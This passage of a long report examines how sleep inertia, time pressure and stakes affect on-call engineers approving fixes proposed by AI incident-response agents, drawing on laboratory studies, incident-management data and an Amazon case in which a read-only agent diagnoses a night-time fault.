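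Twelve minutes is close to the recovery time in the Fire Chief scores, but much shorter than the two hours or more in some laboratory work. Part of the difference may come from who took the tests. Only a little more than half of the doctors completed them, because 15% never fell asleep, a real call woke another 25% before testing could begin, and 5% were too impaired to finish. The results therefore exclude the doctors who had the most trouble waking.

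The doctors also slept lightly. Of the remaining wakings, 42% were from deep sleep, while Pisani and Bruck woke each participant from deep sleep once. Being on call may cause lighter sleep. In *On-Call Duty Effects on Sleep-State Physiological Stability in Male Medical Interns*, 13 interns spent 15% of their sleep in a stable state on a night on call, down from 28% the night before.

The researchers compared the doctors who had just woken with doctors who were already awake. Someone awake in the middle of a night shift is probably tired too, which makes "normal" easier for the woken doctors to reach. Excitement could also speed recovery. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* reports that firefighters describe an "adrenaline rush" when a call is confirmed, although a scheduled test seems unlikely to have the same effect.

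An engineer on call at home may be worse off than these doctors, because someone who sleeps in their own bed and is paged only once every few weeks is more likely to be in deep sleep when the page comes.

### Feeling alert and taking suggestions

The experiments suggest that engineers often can't tell when they are impaired, so they may not know to take longer over a proposal or ask a colleague to look at it. Pisani and Bruck asked their players every six minutes how sleepy and how clear-headed they felt, and found no significant correlation between the answers and the scores. After REM sleep, players still felt unusually sleepy at 30 minutes, long after their scores had first recovered.

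People can also overestimate how far they have recovered. In the 1999 tests, the feeling of alertness returned faster than performance. According to the fitted curves, people had lost nearly 80% of their initial sleepiness an hour after waking but had made up less than 60% of their performance gap. *Do people have insight into their cognitive performance after being woken?*, a University of Melbourne student project, found only weak links between people's self-ratings and their performance. Forty people attempted it on their own computers in the morning, rating themselves and taking short tests for an hour. An engineer saying they feel fine is therefore poor evidence that they are fit to approve a fix.

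Grogginess might also make people rely more on whatever answer is in front of them. Frech, Häusser and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, using a set-up much like being paged. They phoned 104 students and staff of a German university, one group between 2:30 and 4:00 in the morning and the other between the same hours in the afternoon. Everyone then had to complete an online questionnaire immediately. Some questions showed a number and then asked for an estimate, such as the height of Kilimanjaro. Others gave a seller's opening price for a house or a car and asked for a counteroffer.

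Both groups' answers shifted toward the suggested numbers by about the same amount, even though the people who had been asleep reported feeling sleepier (5.3 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and putting in less effort.

This is mildly reassuring for approval gates, because an agent's proposal also gives an answer to someone who hasn't yet thought about the problem. But catching a wrong fix, unlike guessing about a mountain, may require opening a log or looking for a recent configuration change, so the lower effort could matter much more there. Frech and colleagues also cite an experiment in which junior officers woken early in the morning by a simulated crisis were markedly worse at extracting information and planning than a group tested by day.

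### An approval due within five minutes

An engineer with Google's five-minute response time might wake at the page, open the agent's proposal three minutes later and decide two minutes after that. The whole decision would fall in the period when the anaesthetists did worst and the Fire Chief players woken from deep sleep scored between half and three-quarters of their normal level. The invented shop's engineer opened the proposal seven minutes after acknowledging the page and accepted it at ten minutes. On the Fire Chief players' curve, that engineer would still be at about 70% of normal.

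In the earlier break-even example, approvers caught 60% of wrong fixes, and a six-minute wait reduced downtime on average if the average wrong fix would add more than 200 minutes. If sleep inertia reduced the share caught by the same proportion as it reduced the first Fire Chief score, approvers would catch only 31%, and the threshold would rise to about 390 minutes.

Waiting until the engineer is more awake would not necessarily help. Delaying the decision from the third minute to the twelfth would raise the share of wrong fixes caught from 31% to about 58%, but it would add nine minutes to every outage. By the same arithmetic, the delay is worthwhile only if the average wrong fix would add more than 11 hours of downtime. It may make sense for a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting data, but for a routine restart it could add more downtime than it prevents.

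Paging the engineer at the alarm avoids some of this trade-off. In the earlier example, where the agent takes ten minutes and the engineer takes six, paging at the alarm restores service sooner and gives the engineer four more minutes to wake up, because the review starts ten minutes after the page instead of six.

These calculations use scores from the game Fire Chief as if they were the chance of catching a bad fix, and nobody knows how closely the two match. The game rewards quick action in a changing situation, while reviewing a proposal involves reading and questioning it, which sleep inertia may affect either less or more. The main laboratory studies had between nine and 12 participants, mostly healthy young adults. No published trial appears to have woken engineers at night and asked them to approve or refuse a mix of sound and faulty fixes.

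Accident records from other occupations are consistent with the experiments but are weaker evidence. *On-call work and sleep* (Gupta, Dominiak and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 400 United States Air Force accidents in which pilot error contributed most often during the first hour after the pilots woke. One can't say how much sleep inertia raised the risk without knowing how many flights pilots made in that hour.

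### Light, caffeine and exercise

In 2022, Kovac and colleagues wrote that no remedy used after waking had significantly reduced sleep inertia within the first ten minutes in a controlled experiment. Some remedies work later. In a trial described by Gupta and colleagues, people who chewed gum with 100 milligrams of caffeine as soon as they woke had faster reactions 12 to 18 minutes later. In another, one minute of very bright light made people feel less sleepy after 15 minutes and improved their memory and reactions. Santhi, Groeger and colleagues (2013), in *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, tested 11 people under different lights and concluded that more blue light alone might not be enough to reduce sleep inertia.

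Exercise looked more promising in a trial from August 2026. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues divided 42 people into three groups. For the first five minutes after waking, one group did breathing exercises, loosened their necks, shoulders and arms, and did squats. Another did a memory task, and the third just tapped a space bar. In the first 20 minutes, the exercise group reacted 49 milliseconds faster than the space-bar group and had 2.3 fewer lapses (responses that took more than half a second). The memory task also helped, but less consistently.

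Those five minutes equal the full response time Google allows for an urgent page. The first test came after the exercises, so the trial doesn't show how people would have performed in the meantime. The volunteers woke at seven in the morning and had practised the routine every day for a week. Both they and the researchers knew who was in which group. Reaction time is also only a small part of judging a fix. Still, the routine needs no equipment, and an engineer whose agent takes ten minutes to investigate would have time for it.

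Emergency workers often don't have that time. Kovac and colleagues surveyed 92 of them in Australia, including firefighters, ambulance crews and police. About 67% were concerned about sleep inertia when they responded to a call, and lack of time was a major obstacle to countering it.

### Getting back to sleep

Caffeine or exercise may wake someone up properly but also keep them awake afterwards. This matters for approvals because the work can be over in minutes, and the engineer then wants to go back to bed. Falling asleep again is often difficult even without these remedies. In a study that Gupta and colleagues cite, 70% of on-call workers reported trouble doing so after a call. Introducing a new study of orthopaedic surgeons on call at home, Schmitz (2025) notes in *A Good Night's Sleep?* that just answering the phone can be enough to disturb sleep.

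Fifteen people chewed either the caffeine gum or a placebo after waking at 1 a.m., and when they went back to bed about half an hour later, both groups fell asleep about equally fast. But the need for sleep is so strong at that hour that it may have hidden the caffeine's effect, and the researchers didn't measure how well people slept afterwards. Gupta and colleagues suggest keeping caffeine for long calls, which probably rules it out for an engineer who gets up only to approve a restart.

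The effects continue into the next day. Gupta and colleagues cite a survey of 70 medical residents in which 49% reported having fallen asleep while driving home, and 90% of those incidents followed a night on call. Residents work far longer hours than most engineers, so the rate doesn't apply to them. But according to *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep*, on-call work can disturb sleep even on nights without a call, and people who sleep badly while on call report more fatigue the next day. The paper lists information technology among the industries that commonly use on-call work.

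Lost sleep also makes the next waking harder. Beauchamps and colleagues tested their volunteers after a normal night and again after a night without sleep followed by three hours in bed, and sleep inertia was significantly worse the second time. That is harsher than one interrupted night, but several pages in a week could have a similar, smaller effect. An approval gate that wakes an engineer for every minor fault may therefore leave them less able to judge a serious one later in the week, and the downtime calculation leaves out this effect. The emergency workers in Kovac and colleagues' survey suggested shorter on-call periods and better screening of calls, so that fewer false alarms would wake them.

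## Experiments: judging machine advice under time pressure

Even a wide-awake engineer may hurry a review during an outage. The earlier calculation of the best checking time assumed that a shorter review catches fewer wrong fixes, but a rushed person might waste less time and catch just as many. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and putting some of the participants under time pressure.

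### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. The usual measure is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. If a person accepts six of ten wrong recommendations, their overreliance is 60%. When the only choices are to accept or refuse, the remaining 40% is the catch rate *c* in the break-even formula.

Measuring overreliance alone can mislead, since a person who rejects all advice shows no overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. People rely on a machine appropriately if they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones and act accordingly.

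An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both figures matter. The machine's advice was wrong a quarter of the time, and participants saw it through one of four interfaces. With the first interface, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and followed 67.8% of the correct advice. With the last, they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice but followed 77.4% of the correct advice. They were more willing to go along with the machine but no better at spotting its mistakes. At an approval gate, the same shift would let more bad fixes through and hold up fewer good ones. The experiment did not vary time limits, but hurry could have a similar effect.

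People make some of the same mistakes even without advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, counts every wrong answer a person gives where the AI is also wrong, so even the control group, which saw no suggestions, has an error rate. That rate was significantly lower than in the groups that saw suggestions, so the bad advice did cause extra errors. A stricter method counts only cases where someone first answers correctly alone and then switches to a wrong answer after wrong advice. This gives a much smaller number, and percentages from the two methods aren't comparable.

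### Treating aliens against the clock

The clearest evidence that hurry increases overreliance comes from a set of logic puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants play doctors who treat sick aliens. Each alien has symptoms and its own set of rules, for example that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together require tranquilizers. Some rules depend on the results of others, so finding the best medicine takes several steps.

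The researchers scripted the machine's advice to name the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. They counted overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answer. This is a little broader than accepting wrong advice, and probably an easier mistake to make, because a second-best medicine looks correct when someone checks it.

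One group saw the advice together with the puzzle. A second group answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth group never got advice. For the hurried participants, a timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. It turned red at zero and went on into negative numbers, but participants could keep working.

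In the larger of two experiments, 316 people recruited online worked for 20 minutes each, either with timers throughout or without them.

| When participants saw the advice | Overreliance, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers → timers | Average score, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| After answering alone | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |
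| Random mix | 50% → 44% | 76 → 54 | 73% → 73% |
| Never | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |

When participants saw the advice from the start, as an engineer sees an agent's proposal, they resisted 59% of the faulty recommendations when calm but only 41% when rushed, a statistically significant drop.

Their average score hardly changed, though, presumably because they also followed good advice more readily, which made up for most of the extra errors. An organisation that tracked only how often its approvers decided correctly would see almost no difference.

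The hurried participants were also arguably right to rely more on advice, since their own reasoning had got worse. Without advice, the average score fell from 66% to 51% under time pressure, so a rushed person did far better with the machine than alone. Relying more on advice becomes unwise when a wrong answer does much more harm than a slow one, but the puzzles didn't have that imbalance, since every alien counted the same.

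Time pressure saved 35 seconds per decision, but the share of faulty advice that participants caught fell by 18 percentage points. If the same figures held for an approval gate and one fix in 20 were wrong, rushing the review would reduce expected downtime only if each wrong fix that got approved added less than about 65 minutes of downtime on average.

The smaller experiment gave a weaker result. Its 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, alternating between timed and untimed. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, overreliance rose from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, which could be chance. The effect may have been weak partly because people who had worked against the clock kept up the faster pace in the untimed blocks. An engineer who has approved several urgent fixes in one night might likewise rush a later one that could wait.

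How often people see advice may also affect how readily they follow it. Without timers, participants in the mixed group followed advice that came with the puzzle more readily than people who had it every time. With timers, this difference disappeared. An engineer who is on call one week in six sees an agent's proposals only occasionally, which could make them more willing to accept one even without time pressure.

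### Answering before seeing the advice

Under time pressure, overreliance was 44% among participants who had to answer before seeing the machine's advice and 59% among those who saw it at once, but those who answered first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second, though personality questionnaires did not reliably predict who they would be. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half of the participants scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they didn't.

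Forming an independent view would take much longer during an outage. It takes under a minute for an alien, but for a failing checkout program the reviewer would have to diagnose the fault without the agent's help, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Suppose this takes five extra minutes and raises the share of wrong fixes caught by the same 15 percentage points. If one fix in 20 is wrong, the extra time reduces total downtime only if the average wrong fix would add more than about 11 hours.

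The effect of time pressure also seems to depend on whether people see the machine's advice before or after making their own decision. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which people decided first and then saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the machine less. People in a hurry may keep whatever answer they already have, including the machine's if they saw it first, which would fit both results.

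### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Members of the public solving puzzles may be easier to mislead than specialists doing familiar work. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and two weeks later estimated the same images again with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

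Some genetic tests work only if a sample contains enough tumour cells. The threshold for the test the researchers had in mind was 25%, so they counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. They then looked for cases in which a pathologist's first estimate, made without the AI, was right, but the AI's estimate and the pathologist's second estimate were both wrong.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
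|---|---|---|
| Right estimates that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average error in all estimates with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average error in all estimates without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes overreliance more severe but not more frequent. It did not change how often pathologists abandoned a right answer after wrong advice, but those who did so under time pressure ended up further from the correct answer.

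Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. With only 19 cases in each column, the hurried rate could be about four percentage points higher or lower than the unhurried one, even if every estimate is independent. Four points is more than half of the rate itself. The gap in severity is about eight points, but individual errors varied so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The researchers did not test these figures for statistical significance. Nobody estimated the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 cases may be ordinary changes of mind about a sample near the line.

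A further analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), gives a firmer result. It measured how far each pathologist's second estimate moved from their first towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The average was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one, a small but statistically significant increase. Pathologists also moved towards poor advice, though less than towards good advice.

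Hurried pathologists relied more on the AI but crossed the 25% line no more often. This may be because a pathologist can move part of the way towards a wrong number without crossing the line. An approver can only accept or refuse, so a slightly stronger influence from the AI matters only when it changes the decision.

The 38 cases make up about 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI, but the 560 include all the images on which the AI was right, so it doesn't follow that pathologists catch 93% of the machine's errors. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, 140 estimates would have been made with wrong advice, and the 38 cases would be 27% of those.

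Experience offered some protection. In the model from Rosbach and colleagues' later paper, a pathologist with over 15 years of experience scores about 0.18 lower on the 0-to-1 scale than one with under five years. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence in an approval is a poor sign that someone has checked it. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI was wrong and showed only its verdict, tutors went wrong in 66% of cases, compared with about 76% for lay participants. When the AI gave written reasoning instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. An operations agent normally sends its reasoning along with the fix, which may cancel some of a senior engineer's advantage.

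### Four seconds to decide on an attack

An experiment with much shorter time limits was inconclusive. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. The participants had 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI. In some scenarios the right choice was obvious, and in others an attack would remove enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure.

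The participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't, and 60% of the difficult ones. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these choices, but participants felt less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with a 15-second limit and 71 with a four-second limit.

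Salatino and colleagues suggest that this result supports a link between time pressure and overreliance. But they don't report how often the AI was wrong or how often people followed its wrong advice, so the experiment can't show that link. An approver who feels less responsible for a fix may check it less carefully, though the drop in felt responsibility was slight, at two points on a 200-point scale.

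Salatino and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, which is very close to what an approver does. Participants detected fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. In Rieger and Manzey (2022), people searched X-rays of luggage with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Salatino and colleagues emphasize that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite the same experiment as a case of people relying less on the machine in time-critical situations. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people can follow a lot of bad advice when hurried and still follow less of it than they would with more time.

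### Losing suspicion of a poor adviser

*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis from Utrecht University, helps explain how hurry might affect people's judgment of advice. In the experiment, 74 people judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with enough time or under time pressure. Some participants had a human adviser and others an AI. Each person received some advice that was right 60% of the time and some that was right 80% of the time.

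The analysis of answers and response times used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches one of two limits. In this model, advice can change how people take in the evidence, or it can move their starting point closer to one answer, so that they need less evidence to choose it. In this experiment, advice mainly moved the starting point, and people leaned more towards agreeing with it when the advice was better and when they were under time pressure.

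With enough time, people tended to go against the advice of an AI that was right 60% of the time. Under time pressure they did this less, but they didn't rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time. By contrast, time pressure significantly increased agreement with human advisers only when their advice was highly accurate.

This suggests that hurrying engineers at an approval gate does the most harm when they have already learned to doubt the agent. But it isn't clear that the suspicion in the experiment was useful, since advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than a coin toss. In an outage, engineers would need to doubt the particular fixes that are wrong, and their general tendency to trust or distrust the agent doesn't show whether they do.

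### When mistakes cost money

An outage combines time pressure with high stakes, and experiments can separate the two. A time limit takes away an approver's opportunity to check, while high stakes give the approver a reason to check more. High stakes might therefore offset some of the damage done by hurry.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive, first alone and then with advice from a simple text classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Some participants expected a fixed payment. Others stood to lose part of a bonus for every mistake, either 80 cents from a possible $2 or 10 cents from a possible $1.

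Haduong and Smith concluded that people used the advice more appropriately when the stakes were higher, but their figures support only part of this. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, participants with 80 cents at risk switched more often than those on fixed pay. But they were no better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, and participants with ten cents at risk were worse. High stakes seemed to help people resist bad advice mainly because the comparison was with low stakes. In a second experiment, which also highlighted the words behind each prediction, people with money at risk resisted wrong advice less well than people on fixed pay, and the difference was significant when the stakes were low.

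The 2025 revision by Haduong and Smith reports a new experiment with 302 people from Prolific, another recruitment platform. Half of the advice was wrong again, but this experiment also tested a 30-second time limit. Pay pressure had mixed effects, and the time limit mostly did harm. The change in the headline finding is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 results on rejecting wrong advice, which matter most for an approval gate, were already mixed.

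The hotel task is also limited because participants in the 2024 experiments did no better than guessing, with about 49% of their answers correct. People can't catch errors in a task they are unable to judge, however much money is at stake, and neither can an engineer who doesn't know the failing service.

A different study with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), found that higher stakes made overreliance worse. In it, 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. For one group, the disease was mild and the possible bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening and the possible bonus was £4.50, but keeping all of it required 90% accuracy. There was no time limit. The high-stakes group spent longer on each image when it had the AI's advice, but made more mistakes when the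 AI was wrong.

Johnson then looked at cases in which a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, participants were more likely to keep the right answer when they took longer, with the odds roughly tripling for each standard deviation of extra time. In the high-stakes group, the estimates imply almost no relationship between time taken and keeping the right answer. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgement may have deferred to the AI when the stakes were higher.

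These are associations, since people chose how long to take. Both groups also rated the task as equally important afterwards, which leaves some doubt about how much the stakes affected them. Still, the result suggests that a slow approval is not necessarily a careful one. An engineer might spend five minutes worrying about a fix and then accept it without opening any logs.

Monetary stakes may also affect whether people admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement less often when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. When money depended on their answers, participants withheld judgement more often, with or without advice, and in one of the studies they asked for the AI's advice much less. For an approver, saying "I don't know" would mean asking for more evidence or calling a colleague. The machine's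 proposal may discourage this, though an approver who stands to lose something from a bad decision might do it more often.

### Seconds in a laboratory and minutes in an outage

Time pressure on different tasks is better compared by how much it shortens the time people normally take than by the limit in seconds. A ten-second limit on an image has little direct bearing on a three-minute review of a proposed rollback. In the alien puzzles, people who saw the advice immediately took 54% as long with timers as without. If a careful review of the invented shop's rollback takes three minutes, an equally hurried one would take a little over a minute and a half.

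The experiments also differed in what happened when time ran out. The pathologists' countdown restricted what they could do, the drone task moved on to the next scenario, and the puzzle timer only turned red. The puzzle timer is more like an outage, in which the harm from waiting keeps growing but no deadline ends the review. The puzzle result may therefore be more relevant than the others, even though its participants had the least expertise.

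The puzzles also showed all the necessary information on the screen, whereas checking a fix can mean searching logs. If the check that would reveal a bad fix takes four minutes, a three-minute review can't include it, so shortening reviews may lower the catch rate suddenly instead of gradually. Other bad fixes, such as restarting the wrong database, would be obvious at a glance, and hurry might hardly affect how often reviewers catch them.

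The biggest difference between these experiments and a real outage is probably how often the machine is wrong. The advice was suboptimal 40% of the time in the puzzles and wrong half the time in the hotel task, so participants could learn fairly quickly that they needed to check it. An engineer whose agent has been right 30 times in a row has much less reason to expect an error. Salatino and colleagues cite research linking more reliable systems to more overreliance, and van Rossum's participants relied more on the more accurate advice. Engineers may therefore catch a smaller share of a good agent's errors than participants caught in these experiments.

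The experiments also used older or simpler machines. The puzzles used scripted answers, the pathologists had an image detector trained on a single set of breast cancer images, and the first hotel experiments used a classifier that counts words. A 2026 agent can investigate a fault and present a plausible argument with supporting log entries. Reviewers might find its errors more easily because they have claims to check, or they might be less likely to suspect an error because the argument is plausible. The older experiments can't show which effect is larger.

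### The result that would supply the catch rate

The break-even formula requires the share of wrong fixes that on-call engineers refuse. Of the experiments that varied the time available, the alien puzzles come closest to measuring this, with 59% and 41%, but those figures are for members of the public and include second-best answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports both the share of wrong advice that people override and the share of correct advice that they follow, so one can calculate the errors caught and the good proposals refused. An experiment on approval would need to report both figures for engineers, with and without a failing service to worry about, and separately for harmless and dangerous fixes. Waking some of the engineers first would also show the effect of sleep inertia.

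Such an experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 95 wrong proposals in each condition. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, as in the earlier examples, engineers would have to review about 1,900 proposals under time pressure and another 1,900 without it. Researchers would need far fewer if they made half of the proposals wrong, but the engineers would soon learn to distrust the agent and would probably catch more errors than they do at work.

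## Field observation and surveys: response times and pressure on approvers

On-call software logs when an alarm goes off and when somebody responds, so the companies that sell it can compare thousands of real incidents. Their records give a fair idea of how long a proposed fix may wait for someone to respond, but contain much less about what that person does next.

### How fast paged engineers respond

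For *What does good incident management look like?*, incident.io analysed more than 100,000 incidents at organisations ranging from ten-person start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. A person typically posted the first message in the incident's chat channel four to five minutes after the first alert. Overnight this took nearly twice as long, perhaps eight or nine minutes. Larger organisations tended to be slower, while incident.io's own engineers took about a minute and a half.

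The invented shop's engineer, who opened the proposal nine minutes after the alarm, was therefore about typical for the middle of the night.

The first message is an imperfect measure of when someone started work. Some engineers begin debugging without telling anyone, which makes the response look slower than it was. Others may post from a phone before they reach a laptop.

PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations* (2021) has older data, from January 2019 to April 2021, on how quickly people acknowledge a page. Larger customers cut their average from six minutes to under four as they gained experience with the software. PagerDuty counts an incident as critical only if somebody acknowledges it within four hours, so its averages may leave out pages that went unanswered for longer. Organisations that made more use of PagerDuty's phone app acknowledged pages 40–50% faster, but they didn't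 necessarily start work on the incidents any sooner.

incident.io's response times are medians, so they barely reflect the nights when the first engineer misses a page, which is when an approval gate adds the most downtime. incident.io advises companies to keep such misses below 20% of pages, which suggests that they are common.

The same analysis suggests that paging people early would disturb them more often than the earlier example implied, which assumed that one alarm in four was a real outage. incident.io's rough benchmark is five to ten alerts for each real incident at smaller organisations, and 20 to 40 at larger ones. Not every alert wakes someone, but a large company that paged an engineer for each one would wake people dozens of times to save a few minutes in one outage.

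### Acknowledging a page and reviewing a fix

An engineer can acknowledge a page just to stop the response timer, and some companies use scripts to acknowledge pages automatically. Even a genuine acknowledgement means only that someone knows about the alarm. They may not have seen the agent's proposal, which may not exist yet.

| What the clock measures | Time |
|---|---|
| Page to acknowledgement, larger PagerDuty customers | Under 4 minutes, down from 6 |
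| First alert to first human message, incident.io customers | 4–5 minutes, nearly twice as long overnight |
| First alert to confirmation that the incident is real, incident.io's benchmark | Under 15 minutes, or up to 20 at large companies |
| Fix ready to fix accepted or refused (approval latency) | No public figure found |

No public dataset appears to isolate approval latency. Measuring it requires only two timestamps, one when the proposal is ready and one when somebody accepts or refuses it. A third, when the approver first opens the proposal, would separate waiting time from review time. Products with an Approve button could presumably log all three.

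Until someone publishes such data, we can make a rough estimate of the wait from the response times. Microsoft says its agent finds a fix in two to five minutes. If an engineer is paged at the alarm and takes eight minutes to arrive at night, the fix waits three to six minutes before review starts. If the engineer arrives in five minutes during the day, it waits at most three minutes.

Review time is harder to estimate. According to incident.io's benchmarks, even a team that responds well may need another ten minutes after its first message to confirm that the incident is real. An agent can shorten this by collecting the evidence beforehand. Still, an engineer who approves a fix one minute after arriving has taken much less time than a good team usually needs just to confirm the incident.

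### One sentence after a 2:33 a.m. alarm

A team at Amazon has described an example of a fast night-time decision. The team runs the servers behind Kiro, a coding assistant that offers many AI models. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, answers from one of the models began to stall partway through. Monitoring opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent to investigate.

The agent's diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It gave two possible causes, a bug in the production system or a problem with scaling capacity, and the reasons for ruling out others. It also confirmed that customers were affected and recommended next steps. The on-call engineer read it and replied with one sentence. Somarouthu gives two versions of that reply, an instruction to escalate the problem and an instruction to deal with the bug.

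The engineer had a real choice, which is better than being asked only for a yes. But a one-sentence reply doesn't show whether the engineer spent five minutes on the evidence or went straight to the recommendation. The agent links every claim to the query behind it, so a careful reader can check each one quickly. For ambiguous judgements, it also consults models from three companies and looks for more evidence if they disagree.

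An approver can check an agent's facts and still accept a wrong conclusion. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's model Claude as superhuman at reading logs but still poor at telling causes from coincidences. For example, an approver who confirms that errors began just after a release hasn't established that the release caused them.

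A week before the 2:33 alarm, the agent traced 96.5% of the errors from a fault to two of the server groups, which led to a hidden bug in another system. The fault had first looked like a capacity shortage for an entire model, and an approver who accepted that impression might have added capacity everywhere without fixing anything.

Somarouthu's team doesn't let the agent change the systems it investigates. The agent has read-only credentials for the team's Amazon cloud accounts, so it can't use them to restart a program, undo a release or add capacity. Reading makes up 96.9% of the agent's actions, and Somarouthu says people can put approval gates on the rest. Agents can file tickets with other teams. They also draft new instructions for handling similar faults, and engineers review the drafts. The account is therefore good evidence that an agent can prepare a decision at night, but it doesn't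 show what would happen if the agent carried out fixes without approval.

Somarouthu also says a human investigation wouldn't have started by the time the agent finished. Judging by incident.io's figures, a typical engineer paged at 2:33 would have posted a message by about 2:42, before the agent finished, so the proposal would have waited only for the review. The published timeline stops at 2:47, with the diagnosis on the ticket, so it doesn't show how long the engineer took to decide or when the service recovered.

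### Asking only for strong objections

Google's *Incident Response* describes how software companies took the role of incident commander from the Incident Command System, a method emergency services use. PagerDuty's public training guide for the role, *Incident Commander*, sums up the job as keeping the incident moving towards resolution.

The commander asks the experts what is wrong, what actions are possible and how risky each is. The commander then chooses one, explains the plan and asks for strong objections. If nobody speaks during a short pause, the plan goes ahead. The commander's decision is final, and according to the guide, even a "wrong" decision is better than none. Each task goes to a named person with a time limit, three minutes in one example. An expert who keeps giving long answers to a yes-or-no question can be removed from the call.

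Someone with a vague doubt about a fix has to raise it within seconds, in front of colleagues, and call it a strong objection. Doing so would also prolong the outage, so it is easier to stay quiet.

PagerDuty has good reasons for having the commander ask for objections, though. If the commander asked whether everyone agreed, people would talk over each other and the quieter ones might not answer. PagerDuty also points out that agreement is hard to get from a large group. If ten people took 20 seconds each to give their view, that would take three minutes and 20 seconds, which is most of the downtime allowed in a month at 99.99% availability. Asking for objections gets the commander the most important information and makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they knew the plan would fail.

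The guide also leaves some room for care. The commander should change the plan if new information comes up, give people more time if they need it, and prefer clear communication to brief communication. If an executive joins the call and urges everyone to finish in ten minutes, the commander tells the executive to save such comments until the incident is over.

The advice that a wrong decision beats no decision suits a restart, but it is dangerous for an action that nobody can undo.

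PagerDuty tells incident commanders not to look at graphs or logs themselves, and they don't need deep technical knowledge, so they depend on the experts on the call to catch mistakes. Silence from those experts is harder to interpret when an AI agent proposed the fix. An engineer who proposes a fix has normally looked at the evidence, but with an agent's proposal it's possible that nobody on the call has, and each expert may assume that another one did.

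When assigning work, PagerDuty's incident commanders must never begin a request with "Can someone", because people in a group tend to leave such requests to each other. Commanders could assign the check of an agent's proposal the same way, by giving one named engineer two minutes to look for a conflicting configuration change and then asking what they found. This would delay the decision by two minutes, but the commander would no longer be taking silence as agreement.

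No one knows how often bad fixes go through without anyone objecting. PagerDuty's guide describes what commanders should do but includes no data on the results. The laboratory experiments on hurried decisions give reason to expect people to be somewhat less careful, but they didn't involve group calls.

### When approvers almost always say yes

Many engineers suspect that approval is often a formality. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides from a conference for reliability engineers, Budichenko (2026) asserts that human approval doesn't work because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions. The slide includes no numbers to support this.

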